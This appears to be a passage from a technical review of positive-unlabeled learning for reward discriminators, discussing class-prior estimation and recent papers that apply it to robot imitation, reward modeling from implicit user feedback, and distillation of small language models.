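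A developer could instead estimate η during training, for example by checking a small sample of outputs by hand. The sample has to come from the data the discriminator trains on. If that data is an equal mix of attempts from periods when the policy succeeded 10, 40 and 70 per cent of the time, η should be 40 per cent, even if the current success rate is 70. Other methods estimate η by comparing the unlabeled data with the known positives, but most rely on the same mixture assumption. For the policy that lifted only from the left, q is zero for lifts from the right, so the largest η consistent with the data would be zero even though every attempt succeeded.

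The choice seems to matter less when the unlabeled data do not change. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) trained a PU discriminator on a fixed collection of robot data that contained some expert behavior, and its results were not sensitive to η. It used the PU discriminator only to select examples that were safe to treat as negative, then trained a second discriminator on those. Low success rates cause a separate problem, because the unlabeled data then contain few positives. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) develops a non-negative estimator for such cases, particularly when positives are hard to separate from negatives.

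### PU learning with language models

Two papers from 2026 apply PU learning to language-model training, but neither trains a discriminator by treating the policy's changing outputs as the unlabeled mixture. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on signals such as whether a user copied an answer. A copied answer counts as positive, but an uncopied one may be good or bad. They simulated this feedback from three datasets with known ratings and measured how much of the variation in the ratings each reward model explained.

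| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled answers treated as bad | 12% | 15% | 55% |
| PU risk | 26% | 46% | 60% |
| PU risk with the correction | 28% | 47% | 65% |
| The paper's own method | 31% | 52% | 79% |

Both versions of the PU risk clearly beat treating unlabeled answers as bad, and the correction helped slightly on all three datasets. The paper's own method did better still because it also models how likely users are to give feedback. People often copy a good factual answer but rarely a good reply in casual conversation, so the chance that an uncopied answer is good varies by prompt.

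A PU discriminator for a language-model policy would face a similar problem. The policy may answer easy prompts well nearly every time and hard ones almost never, so a single η would be too low for the easy prompts and too high for the hard ones. On the hard prompts, the correction would train the discriminator to accept bad answers.

*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this setting. It treats one answer from a stronger teacher as the known positive and several answers from the student as unlabeled. The student scores its own answers with the teacher's answer in view, and the method subtracts the score of the teacher's answer from each. It converts the differences into weights that sum to one, then trains the student to distribute its probability among the answers in those proportions. The method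 uses neither the PU risk nor a trained discriminator.

The weights depend on an answer's score difference r through

σ(γr)·exp(r/τ),

where σ is the sigmoid function and γ and τ are settings. When all the answers score far below the teacher's, the sigmoid behaves like an exponential. Lowering every score further then leaves the weights almost unchanged, so a harsh but consistent scorer would not flatten this signal. Kou and colleagues also prove that the weights keep the answers in the order of their scores, so they cannot correct a wrong ranking.

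The method beat GRPO, which was trained with the same kind of self-assigned scores, in all 12 combinations of task and model. For example, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on geometry problems, its win rate against GPT-4o was 72 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for GRPO and 61 per cent before this stage of training. Both methods used the teacher's answer as a reference, so the comparison shows the benefit of the weighting scheme, not of treating the student's answers as unlabeled.

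The evidence for PU discriminators as rewards therefore comes mainly from robots and images. Generative Adversarial Distillation would be a natural place to test them on text. By the end of its training, a judge rated the larger student's responses about as highly as the teacher's, but the discriminator was still being trained to rank every one of them below the teacher's.
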